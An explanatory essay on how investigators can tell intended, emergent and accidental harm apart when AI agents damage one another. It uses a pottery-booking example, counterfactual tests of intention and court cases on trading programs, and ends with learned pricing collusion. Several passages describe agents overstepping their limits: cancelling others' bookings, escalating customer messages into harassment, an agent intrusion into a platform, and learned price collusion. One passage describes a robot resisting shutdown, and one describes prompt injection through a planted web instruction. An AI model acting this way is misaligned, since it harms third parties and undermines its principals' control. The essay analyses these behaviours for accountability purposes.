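# Telling adversarial from accidental harm when AI agents damage one another

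## What investigators have to decide, and how intention can be tested in a program

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. Most agents run on a language model. They already send messages, browse websites, make phone calls and execute code for the people who deploy them, and they encounter other agents as they work. When an agent working for one person or company harms somebody whom another agent serves, an investigator has to decide whether anybody intended the harm, whether it arose from how the agents reacted to each other, or whether something broke. The answer can determine who pays for the harm, who may face punishment and what needs repair.

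Suppose Ines and Karl both want the last place in a Thursday pottery class, and each sends an agent to book it. Ines is her agent's principal, the person it acts for. A small booking service runs the agent for her, so the service is the operator. If Ines ran the agent on her own laptop, she would be both principal and operator. A different company, the developer, made the language model inside the agent. At noon, Ines gets the place. At about the same moment, Karl's session on the class website crashes, and he loses two other bookings he was about to pay for. The website has its access logs, and the operator has the transcript, the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and results during the run.

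### Three findings, and a gap between them

An investigator can find that harm was intended, emergent or accidental. Harm is intended if an operator, an outsider or the agent itself planned it, either as a goal or as a means to something else. Perhaps Ines's agent crashed Karl's session to get rid of a competitor. Harm is emergent if it arises from the learning or interaction of several agents without anyone intending it. Perhaps both agents had learned to retry faster whenever the site slowed down, and their retries slowed it further until it failed. Harm is accidental if it comes from a fault, a misconfiguration or a false belief, for instance a wrong setting that made the agent send every request two hundred times.

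Blame for emergent harm is hard to assign because each participant's blame shrinks as the number of participants grows. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure an agent's blameworthiness by how much more likely its action made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. They give the example of a fishing fleet that destroys its own stock. If nearly every boat overfishes, one skipper's restraint would change almost nothing, so each skipper's blameworthiness is low and can fall well below an equal share of the blame. If the fleet is treated as a single actor, its blameworthiness is close to 1. They leave open how to divide that collective blame among the boats.

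None of the three findings covers side effects, which are results that were foreseen or foreseeable but were neither the aim nor a means to it. Suppose Ines's agent worked as designed, correctly predicted that a burst of rapid requests would crash Karl's session, and sent the burst because speed would win the place. Nobody aimed at the crash, Karl's agent did nothing to provoke it, and no setting or belief was wrong. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, expects algorithms to do criminal kinds of harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, since a program with a single objective may pursue it by methods that any person would reject as careless. An investigator limited to the three findings would have to call such a case an accident, which is too lenient, or an attack, which is false.

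### Whose aim it was

Talk of intention in these cases combines three questions: what the agent's plan aimed at, what its operator wanted, and whether an outsider steered the agent. The answers can differ within one incident. If Ines's agent cancels another customer's booking to free a place in a class, that harm was a deliberate part of its plan, even though the booking service had asked only for a place and did not foresee the cancellation.

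Ashton points out that when an algorithm learns its own behaviour, a finding that the program intended something does not establish that its principal did. The finding may still be evidence about the principal, because an owner who could have tested the program for harmful intent has a weaker claim to ignorance, and courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies harm by the operator's wishes alone, calling it unintentional whenever the operator did not seek it. In one example, an agent told to reduce cancellations among a firm's customers finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until they amount to harassment. The paper classes this as unintentional harm, along with the 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. This scheme suits the paper's purpose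 of tracing agents back to the accounts that run them, because an operator who meant no harm is unlikely to be hiding. But it is too coarse to describe what the agent did in the cancellations example, where it used pressure on customers as its means of keeping them.

An outsider can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent mistakes for instructions. If somebody had hidden an instruction on the pottery page for visiting agents to cancel other people's bookings, Ines's agent might have carried out the outsider's harmful plan, which neither Ines nor the booking service wanted. Investigators would then find that the outsider intended the harm.

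### Four states of mind

Criminal law has long graded wrongdoers by their state of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute from the American Law Institute that many US states have adopted at least in part, defines four levels of culpability. Lawyers dispute whether a machine can have any of the mental states involved, so it is easiest to imagine a human assistant sending the agent's requests by hand.

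- Purpose: causing the result is his conscious object. He floods the site in order to knock Karl out.
- Knowledge: he is aware that the result is practically certain. He wants only the place, but he knows that the flood will knock Karl out.
- Recklessness: he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. He knows that the flood may well disconnect other customers and sends it regardless.
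- Negligence: he should be aware of such a risk and is not. It never occurs to him that two hundred requests a second could affect anybody else.

Below negligence lies the blameless accident. The levels are cumulative, so proof of purpose also satisfies a law that demands only recklessness.

The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters most for agents, because it separates harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021, available on FindLaw) illustrates it with two drivers. One steers straight at a neighbour he hates. The other is fleeing a crime, sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, although he would have preferred a clear road. Kagan treats both as using force against a known victim, but not reckless drivers. So arguing that the crash was only a by-product may reduce purpose to knowledge without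 helping the driver much.

### The counterfactual test

Investigators still need a way to identify purpose in a program, and one line of work in computer science defines intention without relying on consciousness. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have had no reason to choose its action had that outcome been certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were going to receive the payout anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intended to get the money. He would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

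The idea goes back to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who state it in terms of expected utility (EU), the value an agent places on the possible results of an action, weighted by how likely it takes each one to be. Let *a* be the action taken, *a′* the best alternative in some comparison set, and *O* the outcome in question. The agent acted in order to affect *O* if

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

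and if the inequality fails for anything less than *O*. Sometimes *O* has to be a set of outcomes, because an agent can have several reasons for one act. Their example is a man who plants a bomb under a table where two people will lunch, and who values each death at 50 points. He would plant it even if one of them were sure to die anyway, and so a test that took the deaths singly would find that he intended neither. Fixing both together removes his reason, so both count.

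In two versions of the pottery case, the agent earns 100 points for getting the place and loses 1 point for any step beyond an ordinary request.

In the first version, the class is full and a stranger has the last place. An ordinary request puts Ines on the waiting list, with a 10% chance of a place. The agent instead cancels the stranger's booking to take the place, which works 90% of the time. In the second version, one place is free. An ordinary request gets it 30% of the time, and a burst of rapid requests gets it 80% of the time. The burst also crashes Karl's session, but only after the place has been taken, so the crash doesn't improve Ines's chances.

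| | Cancelling the stranger's booking | Sending rapid requests |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent chose | 0.90 × 100 − 1 = 89 | 0.80 × 100 − 1 = 79 |
| An ordinary request | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 |
| An ordinary request, if the harm were certain to happen anyway | 0.90 × 100 = 90 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 |
| Status of the harm | a means, so intended | a side effect |

If the stranger's booking were going to vanish by itself, the agent could expect 90 points from an ordinary request and 89 from cancelling. It would no longer have a reason to cancel, so it intended the cancellation. If Karl's session were going to crash by itself, an ordinary request would still be worth only 30 points against 79 for the burst. The agent would still send the burst, so it did not intend the crash. It intended to win the place. If its chance of winning were fixed at the 80% the burst would achieve, an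 ordinary request would be worth 80 points, one more than the burst, and the agent would no longer have a reason to send the burst.

The definition of intention given by Ward and colleagues agrees with the law that a means to an end is intended. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, however good his further purpose. AI safety researchers call this kind of means an instrumental goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off while fetching coffee. Under their definition it resists intentionally, because it could skip resisting if it were sure to stay on anyway.

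Ward and colleagues also fix a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of which particular result an agent intends, which picks the best one the agent considers possible. For example, a video app's software might earn points for every minute a user watches, and the user might sometimes fall asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best possible result for the software, but the software has no influence over it. The older definition counts the minutes of sleep as intended and the minutes the software actually brought about as unintended. Ward and colleagues require that the agent's decision be a cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Under their definition, if Karl's laptop battery had died at noon, Ines's agent would not have intended that, even though it would have benefited greatly.

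Finding that a harm was a side effect does not settle the matter, because the law may punish side effects too. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses the standard example of an owner who puts a bomb on his own aircraft for the insurance money. Under the counterfactual test, he did not intend the passengers' deaths. Under English law, however, a jury may find the intention needed for murder if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated that. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's formal version counts a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either overall or in the cases where the agent achieves its aim.

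The second alternative matters when a plan is unlikely to succeed. A bomb that goes off only 1.5% of the time makes death unlikely overall, but nearly certain if the owner's plan succeeds. Suppose the website blocks 20 of every 100 bursts from the agent, which loses the place and harms nobody. The other 80 win the place, and 76 of them also crash Karl's session. The overall crash rate of 76% is below a 90% threshold, but the rate when the agent succeeds is 95% (76 in 80), so the crash counts as obliquely intended. This calculation requires knowing only that the agent wanted the place, not what else it valued, so oblique intention is the easier finding to prove, provided the investigator can show what the agent expected. A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, may mention other customers losing their connection. Some programs learn which actions are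 rewarded without representing what those actions will cause, and for those, as Ashton notes, there may be no prediction to find.

### Testing by changing the situation

Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent. With a program, an investigator can at least run the situation again. Ward and colleagues turn their definition of intention into a test in which the investigator makes the outcome certain and checks whether the agent still does the same thing. For an agent built on a language model, this can mean resampling, which is restarting the model from a point in the transcript with one thing changed. In the pottery case, the investigator would restart Ines's agent just before the burst, with Karl already disconnected. If the burst still happens, it was probably not meant to cause the crash.

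One example comes from earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained a program on levels where the coin always lay at the far right. When they then put the coin directly in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had never been a sufficient reason for its moves, although its training record looked perfect. A program trained with coins in many places did change course.

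Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. A user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

Another of their trials went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A mechanical reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him, since it stopped once he claimed to know. More likely, the added sentence alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. Changing a prompt to make an outcome certain also gives the model new information. An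 agent that reads "Karl's session has already crashed" may slow down because it has learned that sessions can crash, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that it slowed down because its aim had been met.

### Scoring intention from behaviour

A test by resampling gives a verdict on one outcome at a time and needs a situation that the investigator can edit cleanly. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, grades the evidence instead, and ignores beliefs and reasoning altogether. The method starts from a full model of the environment, with every state, every available action and the probabilities that connect them. For each moment before the harm it computes three probabilities. P_max is the chance of the harm if the agent did everything possible to bring it about, P_min is the chance if it did everything possible to avoid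 it, and P_agent is the chance given how this agent actually behaves. Then

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 1 for an agent that behaves as if it were trying to cause the harm and 0 for an agent that avoids the harm as well as possible. Cano Córdoba calls the denominator, P_max − P_min, agency. It measures how much the agent's choices mattered, and therefore how far to trust the quotient. Even a quotient of 1 means little if, for example, the road is icy and the car will collide whatever the driver does.

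The thesis tests this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing, with a puddle on the road and a parked truck blocking the view. Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if the chance arose, so the right answer was known. He required agency of at least 0.5 for any finding, along with a quotient of at least 0.75 to find intention or at most 0.25 to find its absence. The original collision gave a quotient of 0.73 and agency of 0.18, so he could make neither finding. He then generated variations on the scene, with a drier road, a less cautious pedestrian or no truck. With 20 of these added to the original, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, just enough to find intention.

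In a comparison of three drivers on the same scene, the hostile driver scored 0.86 and the cautious one 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian, was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method returned no verdict. The results are encouraging, but the trial was small. All three drivers were designed by hand to differ, the thesis describes its thresholds as arbitrary, and nobody has compared the scores with human judgements of the same drivers.

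The pottery case exposes a weakness in the quotient. Suppose that, among agents that still try for the place, the most careful would crash Karl's session 6% of the time and the most destructive 96% of the time. Ines's agent crashes it 76% of the time, so its quotient is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78, with agency of 0.90. That counts as a finding of intention, even though the counterfactual test classed the crash as a side effect. Adding scenarios helps. In a class with places to spare, the agent doesn't need a burst, so its crash rate drops to the minimum and its quotient to 0. The average across the two situations is 0.39, an open verdict like the reckless driver's. A high score from a single incident is therefore weak evidence that the agent intended the harm, and an investigator should check whether the score stays high in situations where the harm would not have served the agent's task.

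### What the tests depend on

Both approaches depend on what the agent could have done instead, and the alternative chosen can change which intentions an investigator finds. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Likewise, two investigators may list different intentions from the same transcript if one compares the agent's burst with doing nothing and the other compares it with an ordinary request.

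The finding can also depend on how finely the investigator describes the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. Whoever pulls the lever counts as intending the man's death if the analysis lists only the death, but as intending the collision and not the death if it lists "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" as separate events.

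The same thing happens to Ines's agent if the crash comes early enough to help it. Suppose an ordinary request has a 30% chance of winning the place while Karl is connected and 60% once he is gone. The burst also secures a better position in the queue, which would raise those chances to 50% and 80%. An analyst who lists only Karl's session and the final booking will find the crash unintended, because an ordinary request with the crash guaranteed scores only 60 points against the burst's 79, and the booking is a sufficient reason without the crash. A second analyst adds the agent's position in the queue to the list. Neither the position (50 points) nor the crash (60) is enough alone, but together they bring an ordinary request to 80, so the crash becomes part of what the agent intended. Because the finding can change when the incident has not, it is safer to settle the list of outcomes before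 looking at the result, and to report whether a more detailed list would have altered it.

A test of intention can also go wrong when the agent has false beliefs. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car whose camera misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80. The car behaves like one that deliberately speeds in slow zones, and his score would rate it as one, although it is trying to keep to the limit. He defends this result on the ground that other road users face the same danger either way. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it does not help investigators tell an attack from an accident, so they have to examine the perception system. The counterfactual definition handles such a case correctly in principle because it works from the agent's own beliefs, but investigators then have to know what those beliefs are. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear to what extent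 a language model has stable beliefs.

Finally, Cano Córdoba's model contains a single decision-maker. It represents the pedestrian as a set of probabilities, and would represent Karl's agent the same way. That is reasonable for working out what Ines's agent was doing. But if each agent speeds up because the other has, the site can go down even though both score low on any intention to bring it down. An investigator who examines the agents one at a time will not find the cause.

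## Trading programs that cost each other's owners money

Trading programs were costing each other's owners money long before anyone built agents on language models. The programs in the three disputes below followed rules written by people, so investigators could read the code, look up the settings and question the programmers. Judges, jurors and economists still disagreed about what the parties had done to one another.

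### Quoine v B2C2

On the night of 19 April 2017, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin each, the ether was worth about 12 bitcoin. The buyers were two customers of Quoine, which ran the exchange, and neither had chosen the price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose state of mind counts when two programs make a contract.

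The trouble had begun six days earlier, on 13 April, when Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to its Quoter program. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, meaning that it constantly offered to buy and sell so that customers could always find someone to trade with. The Quoter set those offers from prices on other exchanges. After the password change, it lost its price feed and stopped placing orders. No alert went out because such alerts were turned off. As traders used up the remaining orders, the order book, the list of open offers, slowly emptied.

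By the 19th the order book was so thin that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who were trading with borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, as possibly unable to repay their loans. The software had valued their positions by simulating what it would cost to close them at the prices on the book. It then bought ether for them at the best price available, without checking whether they could afford it. Pulsar held about 13.5 bitcoin, and the software spent about 3,000 on its behalf.

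The best price available came from B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignoring very small ones. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the program, had foreseen that it would fail if the order book were ever empty, so he gave it a fallback price, known as a deep price, of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. A court can also undo a contract if the other side only should have known, but behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 learned of the trades until morning, so the court had to work out how a firm could know of a mistake in a contract when no one there knew the contract was being made.

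Four of the five appeal judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Since it could do only what Boonen had set it to do, the judges inferred his purpose in writing it from the orders it placed. The trial judge had considered Boonen's state of mind only when he wrote the relevant code. The appeal judges extended the period to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, a firm could discover a fault at an exchange, leave its program running to profit from it, and argue in its defence that the code had been written innocently.

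Within that period, the question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such mistakes. Critics of the trial judgment had objected that no programmer can know of a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake.

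The evidence was as follows.

| Evidence | What the majority accepted | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback price in the code | Boonen knew the program would offer ether at 10 bitcoin if the book emptied | Why he wanted a price so far above the market |
| Earlier settings: "a very high number", then 50, then 10 | He had legitimate reasons for lowering the price | Whether he also hoped that somebody would pay it |
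| A change he made to the program on 13 April, the day of Quoine's lapse | A coincidence; he knew nothing of the lapse | Anything about his reasons for the fallback price, which he had set earlier |
| His email the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently" | The reaction of a man who had not planned for this | What he had expected when he wrote the code |

Boonen's best argument was that, to anticipate the trades, he would have had to foresee a lapse at Quoine, an order book that emptied over six days, and forced purchases on behalf of borrowers. The majority called this combination a perfect storm. Quoine had no evidence that he had ever thought about the borrowers.

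It is harder to explain why the number was so high. The program needed some price to start from, but one near the market rate would also have kept it running. Boonen testified that the high figure protected B2C2 if it ever had to trade in extremely abnormal conditions. The trial judge believed him, although he found the question of what Boonen knew the most troubling part of the case. He concluded that the setting was opportunistic, since it left B2C2 well placed to profit from an unlikely event, but not sinister. The appeal judges, who had not heard the witnesses, were reluctant to overturn that finding. It therefore depends heavily on Boonen's account of his own reasons. Rerunning the program could not have tested that account, because the program would have offered the same price every time the order book emptied, whatever he had hoped for.

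The majority also doubted that there had been the right kind of mistake. The two buyers had wrongly trusted the exchange to work, but the programs had agreed on the price as designed. The judges compared Quoine's fault to a false statement by Quoine to its own customers, for which B2C2 was not responsible. A risk notice on Quoine's website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract and that B2C2 was entitled to its bitcoin.

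Lord Mance, the fifth judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades, although he did not think B2C2 had set a trap. He objected that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet, because a programmer cannot foresee a particular trade and will nearly always be able to imagine some innocent reason for a strange price. He proposed asking instead what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the facts. Boonen's email was evidence of this, since he had diagnosed a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that a firm should return a windfall it recognises as an error if nobody else has come to rely on it.

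The majority thought this artificial, because the traders had chosen to let their programs make contracts without a human check and had not bargained for a right to review the results. Resale also complicates Mance's approach, because B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. He proposed that a court could refuse to undo a trade if that would hurt an innocent third party, though nobody in this case had argued that it would. His approach has the advantage of letting a court return the money without deciding whether anyone designed the loss.

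The rule of treating a programmer's knowledge as the program's fitted the facts of B2C2 unusually well, because Boonen had designed the program almost alone and was a director of the company that ran it and profited from it. A firm that rents a language model from a developer has no such person, and a pricing program that learns from experience may have no line of code that records a choice like his. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, and the appeal judges confined their rule to deterministic programs.

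### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the sandwich bots

In the American case against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, the dispute was over whether they had committed fraud by taking other traders' money. There was little doubt that they had planned to take it.

Their targets were sandwich bots on the Ethereum network. When a sandwich bot detects a pending purchase of a token, it buys first, lets the customer's order push the price up, and then sells at a profit. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes how the brothers exploited this strategy in April 2023. They placed eight bait transactions, and the bots arranged their own trades around them.

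Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, which computers called validators propose and check. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialised builders order the transactions. An intermediary called a relay holds the finished block and is meant to reveal its contents only after the validator has signed a summary of it. One of the brothers' own validators signed a summary with false values in two fields. The relay released the contents without checking those fields, and the brothers substituted their own transactions. They gained about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. In one example from the trial, a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

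In their opening statement in October 2025, prosecutors called this a "high-speed bait-and-switch", LexisNexis reported. They argued that the brothers had spent months preparing to tamper with the process that traders relied on, and that a validator who takes part in that process presents himself as honest. ForkLog quotes prosecutor Danielle Kudla as telling jurors that no special law covers blockchain fraud, but that people may not lie for personal gain on a blockchain any more than on the telephone.

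The defence replied that the brothers had outplayed aggressive bots in a contest without a referee. It compared this to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. The cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center (2025) filed a brief against the "honest validator" theory. Its executive Peter Van Valkenburgh later explained that the group objected because the theory would let prosecutors impose their own code of conduct on validators.

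Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reported that the trial lasted three weeks and that the jury deliberated for three days without reaching a unanimous verdict. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, after jurors told her that some of them had cried and many had not slept. Their notes suggest that they struggled more with the law than with the facts. ForkLog reports that they repeatedly asked for definitions of words such as "unlawful", "intentional" and "misleading". The lawyers also disagreed about the required state of mind. According to DL News, prosecutors argued that the brothers could be guilty even if they did not know that their actions were illegal. The jurors also had to decide who, if anyone, had been defrauded, and two of the three alleged victims had never come forward or been identified.

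On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers and closed the case, so there will be no second trial. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood capable of influencing its target. Clarke found that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never examined them. The bait transactions contained no misrepresentation. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", though the scheme may have gone against the spirit of MEV-Boost. The remaining charges failed because they depended on the fraud.

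Clarke's point about the fields resembles the counterfactual test, applied to the victim's software. If the relay would have released the same block after receiving true values, the false values did not cause the release. An investigator can check this by rerunning the software with true values, which is a firmer basis for a finding than anyone's memory of what they intended.

The ruling is narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Toon (2026) notes in *Code is Law* that she compared the case with that of Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022 and whose fraud case collapsed in 2025 on similar reasoning. Neither outcome establishes that the losses were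 accidental.

There was strong evidence that the brothers intended the harm. The bait was useful only if bots responded to it, and the brothers' profit came directly out of the bots' accounts, so the bots had to lose money for the brothers to gain it. Months of preparation make an accident even less plausible. The brothers' web searches, which FindLaw says included "how to wash crypto" and a misspelt query about the statute of limitations, are weaker evidence. Someone with a guilty conscience might make these searches, but so might someone who believed his trade was legal and feared that prosecutors would disagree. And no search could show that the relay had relied on a false statement.

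### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below its opening level, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint report on 30 September 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The report centred on a trading program that nobody accused of malice.

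At 2.32 p.m., when traders were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was protecting itself against a fall in shares it already held. Its program was designed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

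The setting made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. As prices fell, however, high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The rising volume made the fund company's program sell faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what it was selling. The E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

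This is emergent harm, with a badly chosen setting early in the chain of events. The code and order records could show how the program responded to volume, but not whether this one order would have caused a crash on a calmer day or how much of the fall the other firms' programs caused.

The crash also led to trades at prices like B2C2's fallback price, but on a much larger scale. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were executed at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Many market makers had withdrawn, leaving only stub quotes, placeholder prices that they posted to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Unlike Quoine, the stock exchanges had rules for clearly erroneous trades, and they cancelled these without examining what the programmers had been thinking.

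On 21 April 2015, British police arrested the trader Navinder Sarao. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders who see a large block of sell orders may expect prices to fall. If they sell in response, the spoofer can profit from the fall in price.

According to the CFTC's complaint, Sarao's program had run for more than two hours on the day of the crash. It kept several large sell orders a few steps above the best available price and moved them as the market moved, so they were unlikely to trade. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders on the E-mini book. The program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before he cancelled them. He made about $879,000 that day. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of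 spoofing, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

Cancelled orders alone would have been weak evidence, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change. Sarao's messages about his software were much stronger evidence. He had asked a software company for a function that would cancel an order whenever the market came close to it. A trader who wants to sell has no use for an order that disappears when a buyer approaches. If other traders had been unable to see the orders, Sarao would have had no reason to place them, so under the counterfactual test he intended to influence those traders.

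That evidence has little bearing on the crash itself. Sarao made money from small price movements and used the same methods on many days when nothing dramatic happened. He also switched the program off at about 2.40 p.m., shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The harm he intended, a small shift in prices at other traders' expense, was real but far smaller than the harm the newspapers blamed him for.

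Sarao's contribution to the crash is still disputed. When the charges became public, the CFTC's head of enforcement said Sarao was significantly responsible for an imbalance between buy and sell orders that was one of the conditions behind the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin used detailed order records to argue that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it. They found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data, and in their simulation a large sell order in a nervous market produced a crash without any spoofing. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on a breakdown in trading between linked markets about a minute before the collapse.

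The evidence suggests that Sarao played a small role. The fund company sold $4.1 billion of contracts, while most of his orders never traded and could affect the market only by influencing other people's decisions. But a simulation that crashes without spoofing shows only that spoofing wasn't necessary for a crash. It doesn't rule out that his two hours of misleading orders had weakened the market somewhat before the large sale arrived, and there is no way to test that directly.

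Boonen's case did not raise the question of what happens when the programmer and the trader are different people, but a later prosecution did. After the crash, Jitesh Thakkar's company had built Sarao a custom trading program, and in 2018 prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. At trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury deadlocked on the other counts, and prosecutors dropped the case. Sarao's guilty plea had established what he intended to do with the program, but the jurors could not agree on whether Thakkar shared that intent.

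## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Boonen typed his fallback price into his code, so a court could ask him why he chose it. Some pricing programs instead learn what to charge by trial and error, so nobody chooses the price. In simulations, these programs often settle on prices well above what competition would produce. Buyers, or the agents that shop for them, then pay more, even though no seller asked for a cartel and the programs never exchanged a message. Of the kinds of harm researchers have studied closely, this is the clearest candidate for emergent harm.

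Economists use the term "tacit collusion" when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement, which competition law mostly does not prohibit. Many economists require more than high prices before they use the term. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, reserve it for prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments, in which each seller keeps its price high because the rival's response would make a price cut unprofitable. Without such a scheme, a high price may be a mistake that a better program would correct.

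### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two identical sellers, each run by a pricing program. In each round, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and customers buy from one of them or from neither. Each program bases its choice only on the two prices from the round before. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate, *Q*, of the profit that will follow from charging that price after that pair, with later rounds counting for less.

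The programs improve these estimates by a standard method called Q-learning. After every round, a program corrects a single cell:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *s* is the pair of prices from the previous round, *a* is the price the program has just charged, and π is the profit it made. The last term is the highest estimate in the row for *s′*, the new pair of prices. The learning rate α determines how far one round moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ determines how much future profit counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If a cell holds 600, the round brings a profit of 32, and the highest estimate in the new row is 620, then the corrected entry is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (32 + 0.95 × 620), or about 603.

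A program usually charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row, but it sometimes picks a price at random to explore. Every choice is random at first, and the chance of a random choice then shrinks to less than 2% after a million rounds in the main experiment. The researchers let each pair of programs play until neither had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 rounds, and they repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs.

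To measure the outcome they used a profit-gain index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns when neither could do better in a single round by changing its price alone. Monopoly profit is what it earns when the two prices maximise the sellers' combined profit. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Suppose that 100 customers arrive in each round and that every item costs its seller $1. The demand formula in the experiment then gives these results:

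| Price both sellers charge | Customers per seller | Profit per seller | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competition) | 47 | $22.29 | 0 |
| $1.78 | 41 | $32.30 | 0.87 |
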